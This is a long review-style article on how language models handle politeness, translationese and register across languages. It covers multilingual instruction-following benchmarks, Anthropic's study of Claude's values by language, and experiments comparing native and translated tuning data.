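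The texts also give translators few chances to choose between formal and informal address, because members of parliament address each other formally and encyclopedia entries don't address the reader. Valentini and colleagues' German classifier could therefore learn how often translators use *auch*, but not whether they use *du* appropriately.

Translation also affects politeness. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) argues that translators often have to choose between accuracy and naturalness. A fully accurate English translation would sometimes have to state the social relation between the speakers, which would sound unnatural, so translators into English tend to leave it out. Those translating from English have to guess it. A model that learns from their guesses may pick up wrong forms of address, even if every sentence sounds natural.

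Translationese and pragmatics overlap most in indirect requests and suggestions, because each language has its own conventional forms for them. In one subtitle line that Kunz and colleagues collected, a character kindly suggests going to bed by saying "Why don't you go get some sleep?" GPT-5 translated it word for word as *Varför går du inte och sover lite?*, which is grammatical but sounds in Swedish more like a real question about why the person is still up. A Swede would be more likely to say *Ska inte du gå och försöka sova lite?* ("shouldn't you go and try to sleep a little?").

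In that example, the English phrasing carries over an English convention, and the kindness is lost. Kunz and colleagues labelled it a shift in meaning, the most common label in their collection. But the label also covers mistranslated metaphors and other errors unrelated to manners, so the counts don't measure how often literal translation changes the tone of a request.

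## What do multilingual instruction-following benchmarks measure?

Multilingual instruction-following benchmarks measure whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as "use no commas", that a short program can check. Judging whether a German sentence sounds translated, by contrast, takes a native reader or a specially trained classifier. Some leaderboards count the benchmark results towards a model's average score in a language. But most of the instructions concern layout, length and spelling, and the few about politeness tell the model which level to use. A high score shows at best that a model can produce polite or casual forms on request, not that it would choose the right one unasked.

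### Orders that a program can check

Most of these tests derive from IFEval, an English benchmark that Jeffrey Zhou and colleagues published in 2023. Its 541 prompts use 25 types of instruction, such as a minimum length, a required keyword or an answer entirely in capitals. Researchers call these instructions verifiable because a program can check whether a reply follows them.

*M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025) includes a Japanese instruction that a program can check. Japanese writing mixes kanji, which are characters of Chinese origin, with two sets of syllable signs, hiragana and katakana. Writers use katakana mainly for foreign names and loanwords. In one prompt, the user asks about an instrument from traditional African music and forbids katakana. Computers store each character as a number, and katakana have their own range, so a program can fail any reply that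 contains a number in that range.

OpenAI's o1 was asked to describe the djembe in Japanese without using katakana. It wrote the instrument's name in hiragana instead of the usual katakana, so the instruction had evidently affected its reply. But it left Africa, Mali and Guinea in katakana, and the reply failed. The instruction was possible to follow, since these names can also be written in hiragana, and Africa has an old kanji spelling. This kind of check doesn't measure whether the description is accurate or whether its tone suits the reader.

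A prompt can contain several instructions, so researchers report two scores. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all instructions that the model followed, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which it followed every one. Strict scoring checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also checks tidied versions, such as one without formatting marks, and accepts the reply if any version passes.

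### New orders for French, Japanese and Spanish

Dussolle and colleagues chose Spanish, French and Japanese because the team included a native speaker of each. Each speaker dropped the types of instruction that made no sense in the language, such as using capital letters in Japanese, and added new ones that native speakers would find easy. A Spanish reply might need a certain number of *ñ*s, and a French one might have to avoid accents or address the user informally. The twelve Japanese additions include writing only in hiragana and ending every sentence the same way. A language model drafted example prompts, and the speakers selected and edited 522 of them.

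The table shows the percentage of instructions each model followed under strict scoring, for six of the eight models. The last column covers only the new Japanese instruction types.

| | English (IFEval) | Spanish | French | Japanese | New Japanese types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 89.8 | 87.8 | 70.4 | 55.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 77.0 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus | 87.3 | 90.5 | 87.0 | 75.7 | 64.8 |
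| o1 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 75.7 | 61.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 86.0 | 82.5 | 81.7 | 65.9 | 54.5 |
| Claude Haiku | 77.3 | 78.8 | 78.3 | 61.9 | 52.3 |

GPT-4o ranked first in English but fifth on the average of the other three languages, while o1 rose from fourth to first. Dussolle and colleagues conclude that developers should test models in the language they need. This advice is sensible, but the change in ranking only weakly supports it, because the top four models are within two points of each other in English and Claude Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o in Japanese is about 15 of 226 instructions.

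The drop in Japanese is a more reliable finding because it appears in every model, and it comes largely from the new instruction types. On the types that Japanese shares with English, o1 followed 84.8% of instructions, close to its English score. So general instruction-following skill seems to carry over almost fully to Japanese. English training may have helped, but scores from finished assistants can't show whether it did.

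The ten instruction types with the lowest scores were all specific to one language. No model produced the required number of *ñ*s. On average, the models followed 14% of instructions to avoid katakana and 34% of instructions to end every sentence the same way. One likely reason is that models process text in tokens and have no direct access to single letters. Dussolle and colleagues suggest testing this with models that process text byte by byte. They also contrast these failures with high English scores on instructions such as using the letter *c* at least 60 times, but a minimum is easier to meet than an exact number.

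Only two of the new instruction types come close to testing conversational norms. One asks for informal address in French, and the models complied in 80 of 88 replies. The other asks for every Japanese sentence to end the same way, which can involve politeness, because using *-masu* throughout would make the whole reply polite. But the check looks at the last few characters and treats every ending alike, so the low score is little evidence of how well the models command speech levels.

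### Translated items and local ones

*Marco-Bench-MIF* (Zeng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adapts IFEval to 30 languages, including German. Google Translate produced a first version, professional translators corrected it, and the researchers replaced many American details, such as Thanksgiving, with local ones.

| | English | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.3 | 84.4 | 80.2 |
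| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.4 | 51.0 | 29.8 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 63.5 | 63.7 | 51.7 |

The gap between English and German ranges from 0 to 20 points. EuroLLM's developers built it for European languages, so the mix of training languages probably matters, though the models differ in many other ways.

Translating a verifiable instruction can require changes to both the instruction and the program that checks the reply. Hindi has no capital letters, so a translator putting an instruction to write in capitals into Hindi has to specify that the reply should be in English. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), a benchmark in English and Chinese for models that also read images, reports that translating the prompts isn't enough if the checks remain English. For example, a program that counts sentences by looking for the English full stop would find none in Japanese, which uses a different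 mark.

Zeng and colleagues report that raw machine translation makes models look 7% to 22% worse than adapted items do, but their detailed results are milder. They call the differences in Arabic and Chinese minimal, and in Yoruba, a West African language, average prompt-level accuracy was 22.1% on adapted items and 19.8% on raw translations. Bad translation is therefore probably a minor problem in German. A bigger problem for measuring conversational norms is that the adapted items are still English instructions with the names changed. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they covered little of subtleties such as Japanese politeness. They also suspect that automatic adaptation left some prompts too formal, which might lead a German model to choose the formal *Sie*.

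In *IndicIFEval*, Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested models in 14 Indian languages, using both translated and local items. For the translated half, they adapted IFEval much as Zeng and colleagues had. For the local half, they took passages from Indian texts, picked out typical keywords, and had Gemini 2.5 write a prompt around each passage. Native speakers checked both halves. The figures below are prompt-level accuracies under loose scoring, averaged over the 14 languages except in the English column.

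| | English | Translated items | Local items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 90.0 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 88.9 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 87.8 | 71.1 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6 | 38.2 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 54.2 | 18.3 | 52.7 |

The top row shows a 27-point drop on the local items, but the smallest models did far better on them than on the translated ones, so the local items aren't simply harder. The top row alone therefore doesn't establish that translated tests hide a weakness. Jayakumar and colleagues warn that the two halves aren't directly comparable, because the local half uses only six types of instruction, most of them about keywords, and covers different topics.

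It is still strange that Gemini 3 Pro scored below Llama 3.1 8B on the local items. One possible reason is that a program searching for an exact word can miss its inflected forms. In German, a search for *Vertrag* ("contract") wouldn't find the plural *Verträge*, so a model that used the plural because its sentence needed it would fail. Jayakumar and colleagues didn't test this, but they found a similar case with Google's Gemma models. When an English prompt required a reply only in another language, Gemma often broke the rule by adding a translation in brackets, though many readers would welcome one.

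The local items use topics and keywords from Indian texts, but their six types of instruction come from the English list, and none of these types concerns politeness.

### Korean speech levels on request

*KITE* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) does include politeness. It has 427 items translated from IFEval and 100 that Korean speakers wrote from scratch. Twenty-five of those 100 test whether a model can switch between polite and casual speech. The other 75 cover acrostic poems, sentences without certain grammatical particles, and the two Korean number systems.

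In one honorific item, the model has to make this casual: *Eoje jeongmal jeulgeowosseoyo. Daeume tto mannayo* ("I had a really good time yesterday. Let's meet again"). Removing the final *-yo* from both sentences is enough. The task requires no information about who is speaking to whom, or whether casual speech would be welcome.

A program scored the replies by splitting each instruction into parts and counting how many the model had followed. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o followed 89.4% of the translated instructions and 61.4% of the Korean ones. HyperCLOVA X, a Korean model, followed 60.6% and 45.7%. Llama 3 8B scored 51.8% on the Korean instructions, ahead of all three Korean models in the study, so training aimed at Korean didn't by itself make a model better at following instructions about Korean. Kim and colleagues give no separate score for honorifics, so GPT-4o could have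 handled them almost perfectly or poorly and still scored 61.4%.

Five Korean students also scored a random fifth of the replies, and their averages for the Korean items correlated with the program's at 0.93. This supports the program's overall ranking of the models, but a random fifth of 100 items contains about five on honorifics, too few to show whether the program judges speech levels correctly. Checking sentence endings by program is probably the right approach, because automatic judges often confuse the Korean polite levels.

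### German, and newer models

There doesn't appear to be a set of verifiable instructions written for German. i6eal (2026) runs a leaderboard of business tasks designed for German, and in June it gave Mistral Large 3 a score of 94 for language quality and style. That single score doesn't show how the model chose between *du* and *Sie*. *IFMTBench* (2026) tests translation instructions in seven languages, including German and Japanese. It changes only the language of the instructions and keeps the source and target languages the same. This can show whether a model understands German instructions less well than English ones, which is a question of ability.

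The Swallow Project, which develops Japanese models, has included the Japanese part of M-IFEval in its leaderboard's average since May 2026, for models including GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5. Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII, 2025) also lists M-IFEval as its test of instruction following. The Japanese part tests whether a model can avoid katakana, so a model's standing in Japanese depends partly on that ability.

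Kawamoto, Itai and Otsuki (2026), in *neoAI-InstructBench*, tried to get closer to real use. They started from questions that employees of a Japanese company had put to its chat system and added two to five instructions to each, for a total of 326 instructions in 100 tasks. GPT-5.2 did best, following 88.3% of the instructions, but it completed only 67% of the tasks. Those figures fit together if its mistakes were independent of each other. With a probability p of following any one instruction, and 34 tasks with two instructions, 26 with three, 20 with four and 20 with five, the expected share of completed tasks is:

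0.34p² + 0.26p³ + 0.20p⁴ + 0.20p⁵

For p = 0.883, this comes to 67%. GPT-5.2 may therefore have had no special trouble combining instructions, only more chances to miss one.

GPT-5.2 followed 87% of the style instructions, which include instructions on tone and politeness. In one task, the model has to explain two programming tools bluntly and without keigo (Japanese honorific language), in three lines whose first characters spell "test". A program checks whatever it can, and another language model judges the rest. Kawamoto and colleagues found some of the judge's verdicts debatable. For instance, the judge failed a reply to a nervous beginner because words such as "forbidden move" might be frightening.

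### Obeying an order and choosing unasked

In all of these politeness items, the prompt specifies the register, so the model doesn't have to choose it. A French assistant that addressed everybody as *vous* by default, even small children, could still get full marks for informal address if it switched to *tu* when told to. A model's default behavior can differ greatly from what it can do on request. For example, OLMo-2-7B wrote African American English when asked but hardly ever by default.

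A response can also pass the checks while following imported norms. For example, a Japanese e-mail could meet every requirement about length and script but still keep American first names and advance thanks, as GPT-4.5's plain translations did.

Low scores on the politeness items would be more informative, because a model that can't write casually when told to is unlikely to do so unasked. Even as a measure of instruction-following, though, the scores need some caution. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) cites evidence that results can vary substantially with the wording of an instruction, even when the requirement and the scoring rule stay the same. Developers also train models on such instructions. The training data for a Korean model, described in *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026), includes requests for replies in an "honorific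 tone", and the instruction data as a whole raised the model's score on its developers' own test by 12 points. Training on these requests helps users who ask for honorifics, but it needn't change how the model responds to everyone else.

The case for these benchmarks is still strong. A scoring program costs almost nothing to run and scores the same reply the same way every time, and anyone can repeat the test on later models. It gives no extra credit for English style, a warm tone or a longer answer. English assumptions can get into the program, but unlike a judge model's preferences, they are visible in the code, where anyone can correct them, as Jayakumar and colleagues did when they adapted the sentence and word counts to Indian scripts.

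Researchers could keep these advantages and still test a model's choices by removing the explicit instruction from a prompt and running the same check on the response. In one M-IFEval prompt, the user requests a love letter to Ken, a boy at the same kindergarten, and tells the model to use only hiragana. Claude Haiku used kanji anyway. Japanese children learn hiragana first, so a thoughtful writer would avoid kanji in that letter without being told. If the prompt mentioned only Ken and the kindergarten, the same program could check whether the model had adapted the letter to its reader. Native speakers would first have to agree on which situations have one clear answer, but only once.

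## Does an assistant behave the same way in every language, and should it?

Anthropic has measured how its assistant Claude behaves in ordinary conversations when users haven't asked for a particular manner, which benchmarks of explicit instructions don't test. It found that Claude is warmer in Hindi and Arabic and more exacting in English and Russian, even after accounting for what users ask about. The cause is unknown, and it isn't obvious that a developer should try to remove the difference.

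### Four axes

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) sampled 309,815 conversations in which a user gave Claude a subjective task, one with no single right answer. The sample included about 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the conversations all took place within two weeks in May.

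Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled every conversation. It marked each of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, as present or absent in Claude's replies, and recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. The researchers controlled for the task, topic and user's values, then looked for values that tend to occur together in Claude's replies. Warm replies, for example, are often encouraging and less often rigorous, so a single number can place a conversation on an axis from warmth to rigor. The analysis produced four such axes.

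| Axis | Strongest towards the first end | Strongest towards the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference (accommodating the user) or caution (guarding against harm) | Arabic | English |
| Warmth or rigor | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candor (admitting uncertainty and errors) or execution (a polished, confident answer) | Dutch | Indonesian |

The languages differ most on warmth and rigor, considerably on candor and execution, and less on the other two axes. Neither German nor Japanese is at either extreme on any axis.

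Together the four axes capture 15% of the variation that remains after the controls. They would capture only about 1% if the 339 values varied equally and independently, so there is some structure, but the axes miss most of the differences between conversations.

Differences between models give a sense of scale. On the first axis, Sonnet 4.6 averages 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 averages 0.24 towards caution, a gap of 0.38. If the positions follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time. A user could notice this difference over many conversations but would be unlikely to notice it in one.

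The labels are the weakest part of the study, because a Claude model judged Claude models. A labeller could also read the same manner differently in different languages. Anthropic describes Claude's warmth in Hindi and Arabic partly as polite language, and some of that politeness may be what the language ordinarily requires, as *Sie* is in a German business letter. The Decoder reports that Anthropic tested the labelling on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but doesn't rule out a remaining bias.

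### Three explanations

In the study, Claude was less exacting in Hindi than in English, which is evidence that English norms don't carry over completely. They may still carry over in part, since Claude could be warmer in Hindi than in English but cooler than a Hindi speaker would expect. The study can't rule this out because it didn't compare Claude's conversations with human ones.

Anthropic suggests several possible causes, and the result fits all of them. One is that character training, the part of post-training that shapes an assistant's personality and values, works better in languages with plenty of data. Claude's manner in Hindi would then reflect the weaker effect of that training. Another is that the type of data varies by language, and a language whose texts are mostly professional writing may teach a model different values from one whose texts are mostly chat. The third is that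 Claude has learned what speakers of each language expect and adapts to it, which would be a transfer of ability.

The amount of text in each language explains the warmth axis fairly well. Russian makes up more than 1% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, while Hindi and Arabic each make up less than 1%. It explains the candor axis badly, because Dutch and Indonesian are at opposite ends of it, yet both exceed 1%. The Dutch have a reputation for frankness, so adaptation would explain this axis better, though a reputation is poor evidence of how people give advice.

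Anthropic's sample could test the first explanation. If character training has little effect in Hindi, the three Claude models should differ less from one another in Hindi than in English, because much of what distinguishes them would come from that training. With 5,000 conversations in each group, the standard error for comparing the gap between two models across the two languages is about 0.03 standard deviations. If the gap of 0.38 between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were half as large in Hindi, the difference would be easy to detect.

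### Evidence from other models

Inside at least one model, the assistant's character varies with the amount of text in a language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, studied Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. They asked it 50 questions, such as what advice it would give for maintaining friendships, first as itself and then in each of 30 roles, including a soldier, a parent and a shaman.

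For each language, the direction that represents being the assistant is the model's average activations as itself minus its average activations while playing a role.

Two such directions have a cosine similarity of 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The directions from two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969. Compared with English, Spanish had a similarity of 0.911 and Swahili 0.378, while the 11 languages with the most web text, including German and Japanese, averaged 0.846. Qwen's ordinary state was also closer to role-play in every other language than in English, and the gap was usually larger for languages with less web text.

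Yoo and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training because they had no access to Qwen's data. GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts and no native speaker checked the translations, which may account for some of the difference. Chinese is an exception, with a similarity to English of only 0.621 even though it has plenty of web text and Qwen's developer is Chinese. A model may therefore develop a separate version of the assistant in a language with a lot of data, instead of moving closer to the English one.

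If one developer's character training were the main cause of such differences, other developers' models should show different patterns. *Clash of Languages* (Wang, 2026) compared 11 models from five countries on political topics, measuring where each model's "neutral" text fell between its own arguments for and against. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. Each model's pattern across languages and topics also correlated with the average of the other ten, with a mean correlation of 0.61. These results suggest a shared cause, most obviously text from the web. But many developers also rely on English post-training, and findings about political neutrality may not apply to warmth.

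Language can also change what a model advises. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, took 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English advice forum and machine-translated them into 12 languages, such as German and Japanese. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, chose whether to advise confronting the other person, withdrawing, or taking a less direct course such as mediation or compromise. In another condition, the models read the question in English and answered in English "as a native speaker" of the other language.

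| Recommended action | English | Other language | English, as a native speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront | 34.1% | 28.8% | 32.3% |
| Less direct course | 52.0% | 57.6% | 53.4% |
| Withdraw | 13.9% | 13.5% | 14.3% |

Using the language itself lowered confrontation by 5.3 points, about three times as much as the native-speaker instruction did. Explicit imitation of a Korean or German speaker therefore doesn't account for most of the shift. These figures are averages over 12 languages, and Won and Hu stress that the results don't show how real speakers would advise a friend. Translation may also have softened some of the questions, particularly in Japanese, where it preserved the meaning least well.

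### What developers ask for

Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have in a document called Claude's constitution. Under the January 2026 version, Claude can adapt its tone and style to the setting, but its underlying values and personality should stay the same, and it should be tactful without giving up honesty. Anthropic says the constitution names values such as warmth, caution and honesty but doesn't specify how they should vary across languages. It also says it "didn't deliberately choose" the differences it measured.

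The 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec*, instructs the assistant not to flatter users and to respond to their ideas and work with constructive criticism instead of easy praise. Taken at face value, this applies equally to a Hindi speaker's business plan and a Russian speaker's, but it doesn't specify how the criticism should sound in either language.

A character document written in English, such as Claude's constitution, might bring English-speaking values with it. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) put questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, to Claude Sonnet 4. Its answers correlated most strongly with Germany's (0.86), while the United States came 14th (0.77). The margins of error overlap, but the results don't support the idea that the model's values are specifically American. The study can't isolate the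 constitution's influence, because it included no version of Claude trained without one. Sonnet 4 is also older than the January 2026 version of the constitution.

Pourdavood then rewrote the questions as requests for advice and added a sentence saying the user was writing from one of 12 countries, including Germany and Japan. This changed how Claude framed its advice but not the position it took. That result is close to the constitution's guidance, though the requests were in English. Won and Hu's results suggest that changing the language can also affect the recommendation.

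### The same candor in different words

In Anthropic's example, a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker each ask Claude to assess the same business plan, and one may end up with a better opinion of it than the other. The case for treating them alike is strong, because either might put their savings into the plan and would need to know if it had a serious flaw.

But equally candid replies may be worded differently in different languages. In Japanese, a reviewer might write that a sales target *wa sukoshi muzukashii kamoshiremasen* ("may be a little difficult"), and many Japanese readers would take this as serious doubt. A literal English translation would sound like a minor reservation. A labeller that read the Japanese literally would therefore underrate its candor, and a developer who changed the reply to match blunt English criticism would make it rude without making it more informative.

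hilaryan (2026), in *One Model, Many Personalities*, takes this side of the argument. A product manager who builds multilingual AI products, hilaryan argues that imposing English-style rigor on every language would be a bias of its own. The same post also says that some of the variation is almost certainly an accident of which texts developers happened to collect, and that people who know each market should decide which is which.

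In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), Baluta, a language examiner with 12 years' experience, compared 216 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in English, German and four Romance languages. The German replies were the shortest, averaging 205 words against 213 in English and 266 in French, and used lists less often than the English ones. When a prompt contained an ambiguous reference, Claude declined to guess its meaning in all three German replies, while in Spanish it chose a reading without comment. Baluta considers the German replies a fitting adaptation to a German preference for settling ambiguities openly.

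Three replies to one prompt can't establish that, and word counts understate the length of German text because German writes compounds such as *Geschäftsplan* ("business plan") as one word. Baluta more usefully observes that sameness can also be a fault. Some replies followed a culturally neutral template where a reader would expect something specific to their own culture. Such replies would pass as successes in a study that only measures differences between languages.

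Some differences in behavior across languages are hard to defend as good manners. If Claude warns an English speaker about a risky clause in a lease but doesn't warn an Arabic speaker about it, the Arabic speaker knows less. The same applies when an Indonesian answer leaves out an uncertainty that the Dutch answer includes. The case for equal treatment is much stronger for warnings and uncertainty than for humor or praise.

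A fair test would therefore compare what readers learn. Researchers could have Claude review one flawed business plan in several languages, then ask native speakers of each to name the main flaw and estimate the plan's chance of success. If Hindi and Russian readers gave similar answers, the extra warmth would affect only the wording. If the Hindi readers missed the flaw or were much more optimistic, the warmth would have obscured the assessment.

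Even a well-judged adaptation to a language's norms can be wrong for a particular person. Arabic is spoken in more than twenty countries, and its speakers don't all share the same norms. Many people who write in Hindi want blunt criticism. They can ask for it, but they have no reason to if they don't know that Claude has softened its feedback.

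## Does training data written in the language itself make a difference?

If a shortage of German or Japanese data causes an assistant's English habits, training on data from German and Japanese speakers should reduce those habits. Developers can add more text in these languages to pretraining, use conversations written by native speakers for supervised fine-tuning, or ask native speakers which answers they prefer.

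Training examples written in the language itself help on some tests and make no difference on others. Extra pretraining text in the language mainly improves knowledge and general quality. The most direct evidence on social norms comes from native preference judgements, which raised Japanese scores slightly. None of this research tested whether a model chooses well between German *du* and *Sie*.

### A few hundred examples can fix the language of the reply

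The best-known argument that developers need little data in each language comes from an experiment on models pretrained mostly on English. Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, tuned two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B and Falcon 7B. They started with 3,200 English conversations from OpenAssistant, a collection in which crowdworkers played both the user and the assistant. They then added Spanish, Russian, German, Chinese and French one at a time, replacing 200 English conversations with each.

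GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the helpfulness of the models' replies to 300 machine-translated prompts on a scale from 1 to 6. Adding a second language to the tuning data clearly raised scores in most languages, and Llama 2 7B's scores levelled off at three tuning languages. Languages in the tuning data had no clear advantage over those outside it.

Part of this gain, probably a large part, comes from replying in the right language. A model tuned only on English tends to answer in English, and any reply in the wrong language scored 1. Tuning on extra languages helped much less on tasks with a fixed answer. Llama 2 7B improved only marginally in German and Chinese at copying an answer out of a passage, did not improve consistently on multiple-choice common-sense questions, and did not improve at all at judging whether one sentence implies another. Its replies in Greek, Hindi and Icelandic remained mostly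 nonsense because it had seen so little of these languages in pretraining.

In *Got Compute, but No Data*, Zosa, Komulainen and Pyysalo (2025) distinguish the language of a model's replies from their quality. They tuned Poro 34B, a model pretrained on English, Finnish and code, on about 4,700 English examples plus a varying number of Finnish ones. They tested it on a Finnish translation of IFEval, a benchmark in which a program can check whether the model followed each instruction.

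| Finnish examples | Replies in Finnish | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 31.4% |
| About 400 | 90% | 32.7% |
| About 900 | 94% | 28.6% |
| About 4,400 | 96% | 34.5% |

The first 400 examples nearly doubled the share of Finnish replies, while the ability to follow instructions went up and down by a few points. Preference tuning then gave similar results with either language. English pairs raised the last figure in the table to 36.7%, Finnish pairs to 36.0% and both together to 37.8%. But Poro produced all the Finnish data by machine translation from English, so the experiment shows the effect of adding Finnish text, not of using Finnish writers or judges.

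Kew and colleagues think that a model acquires its abilities in pretraining and that tuning mainly teaches it which format and language to answer in. If so, a few German examples might be enough to bring out the German manners a model already has. Their tests can't confirm this because the prompts came from English. Kew and colleagues also name cultural awareness as an area where tuning in the particular language may matter more. Even the conversations they used that were originally written in German may not have reflected German manners very well, because OpenAssistant gave its contributors the same guidelines in every language.

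### When native examples beat translated ones

Kew and colleagues also replaced the native conversations with translated ones and found no significant difference in helpfulness. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, found a difference on at least some tests. They tuned eight base models on Spanish, Russian or Chinese, one language at a time. The native examples came from Aya, a dataset for which volunteers wrote prompts and answers in their own language. The translated examples were the same in number and came from Aya's English part, which they translated with Google Translate or Command R, a language model.

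These are the scores of Qwen1.5 7B, averaged over the languages each test covers. The first two tests originated in Russian and Chinese, and the other three are translations from English.

| Test | Native examples | Translated by Command R | Translated by Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian questions about a passage | 37.0 | 34.2 | 27.2 |
| Chinese exam questions | 72.3 | 68.4 | 67.6 |
| Copying an answer from a passage | 34.9 | 24.9 | 22.0 |
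| School mathematics | 40.9 | 38.1 | 40.8 |
| General exam questions | 50.2 | 49.6 | 49.8 |

Training examples written in the language itself helped on tests that originated in that language, and on the translated test where the model had to find the answer and write it out. They made little difference on translated mathematics and translated multiple-choice questions. This makes sense for tests of knowledge, since knowing what a Chinese volunteer would write about hardly helps a model on an exam translated from English.

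On open questions translated from English, GPT-4 Turbo gave the native-tuned Qwen1.5 7B 188 points out of 250, against 137 and 133 for the two versions tuned on translated data. On questions that OpenAssistant contributors had written in Spanish, Russian and Chinese, native examples brought no advantage with either of the two judge models. If native data had taught the models to converse more like native speakers, one would expect the advantage to appear on these questions rather than on the translated ones.

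Training step size may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies. When Chen and colleagues made the steps a hundred times smaller, Qwen's three scores for copying an answer were 30.7, 30.2 and 29.9. This nearly closed the gap, but the native-tuned version also lost four points. Kew and colleagues used steps a tenth the size of Chen and colleagues' usual ones, and most of their data was English in every version. Helpfulness is also a coarse measure, and a judge could easily miss the loss of idiomatic phrasing that translated instructions caused in the Swedish experiments.

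A translated example differs from a native one in both its wording and its subject. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues translated the native Russian and Chinese examples into English and back, which keeps the subjects but adds two rounds of translation errors. On the Chinese exam questions, Qwen1.5 7B scored 67.6 when trained on examples translated from English, 72.3 with native examples, and 70.5 with native examples that Google Translate had translated into English and back. Most of this gap therefore came from what the examples were about. With Command R, however, the back-and-forth translation recovered only half a point of a four-point gap, and the Russian results were mixed. These results only partly support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that missing local knowledge could do more harm than translation errors.

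Their design would work well for German forms of address, which translation into English and back doesn't reliably preserve. If a model tuned on the original examples chose pronouns better than one tuned on the back-translated versions, the original German wording would be the reason. Finding enough examples could be a problem, because Aya's German part has only 241, fewer than its Irish part.

### Making translated prompts less English

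Where native examples are scarce, developers can try to improve translated ones. In *The Art of Asking*, Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) translated about 10,000 real English prompts into each of 12 languages, including German. They used Gemma 3 27B to rewrite each translation to sound more natural, and then to make two more sets from these natural versions, one adapted to the local culture and one more difficult. Gemma also wrote all the answers. They then tuned a separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter base model on each set.

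GPT-4.1 then compared each copy with one tuned on the plain translations. The table shows win rates, with averages over the 12 languages and English.

| Prompts in the tuning data | Difficult questions: German | Difficult questions: average | Creative writing: German | Creative writing: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More natural | 53.3% | 57.8% | 66.2% | 63.8% |
| Culturally adapted | 64.6% | 65.7% | 70.1% | 66.1% |
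| More difficult | 65.3% | 61.8% | 76.6% | 64.6% |

More natural phrasing clearly helped with German creative writing, but its 53.3% win rate on difficult questions, many of them about code and mathematics, is not significantly different from 50%. Cultural adaptation helped with these difficult questions in every language, with win rates from 60% in Slovak to 72% in Ukrainian. Its effect on knowledge of Germany seems small. The culturally adapted version scored 49.6% on questions from German exams, against 48.9% for plain translation.

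The English results make these gains hard to interpret. None of the rewritten prompts were in English, yet English had the highest win rates on the difficult questions, at 80% after the naturalness rewrite and 85% after the cultural one. More natural German prompts can't directly explain better English answers. Either the rewriting improved something more general in the training data, or the plain translations did some general damage. Longer answers could explain part of the effect of the more difficult prompts, whose training answers were over twice as long, but not the effect of cultural adaptation, where the training answers were slightly shorter. Mora and colleagues used no human judges, and the test prompts were also translations.

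The rewriting can also introduce a form of address. One English user asked what the difference is between Thai ginger and regular ginger. The German translation begins *Was ist der Unterschied* ("what is the difference") and addresses nobody. The version rewritten to be more difficult begins *Vergleichen und kontrastieren Sie*, a formal command that closely copies the English exam phrase "compare and contrast". According to Bitkom's survey, almost every German chatbot user would say the informal *du*.

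Translated prompts are also enough for good general quality in Japanese. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) describes a dataset in which people wrote the instructions in English, DeepL translated them, and two open models answered them directly in Japanese. Four of the five models tuned on this data scored higher on Japanese MT-Bench, a test of general answer quality, than their developers' own tuned versions. The tuned models' politeness presumably comes from the two models that wrote the answers, so any English habits in those answers would carry over too.

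### How much of the data is about local life?

Even perfectly translated English training data keeps the subjects that English speakers ask about. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, used a language model to tag 5.6 million texts and prompts from public datasets as cultural or not. The model tagged 65% of a multilingual pretraining sample as cultural, but only 12% of an SFT dataset, 18% of a preference dataset and under 1% of a dataset for training reasoning. Post-training data can be more cultural than this, since the model tagged 68% of the prompts in Aya as cultural.

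The contrast between pretraining and post-training is probably real but smaller than it looks. Sahu and colleagues tagged whole documents from the pretraining data but only the prompts from the post-training data, and longer texts are more likely to mention something cultural. Human annotators also agreed only weakly about what counts as cultural, and the tags cover 95% of translation requests. The tags mostly mark facts, foods, holidays and names, so they don't show how often the data contains an appropriately worded request to a stranger.

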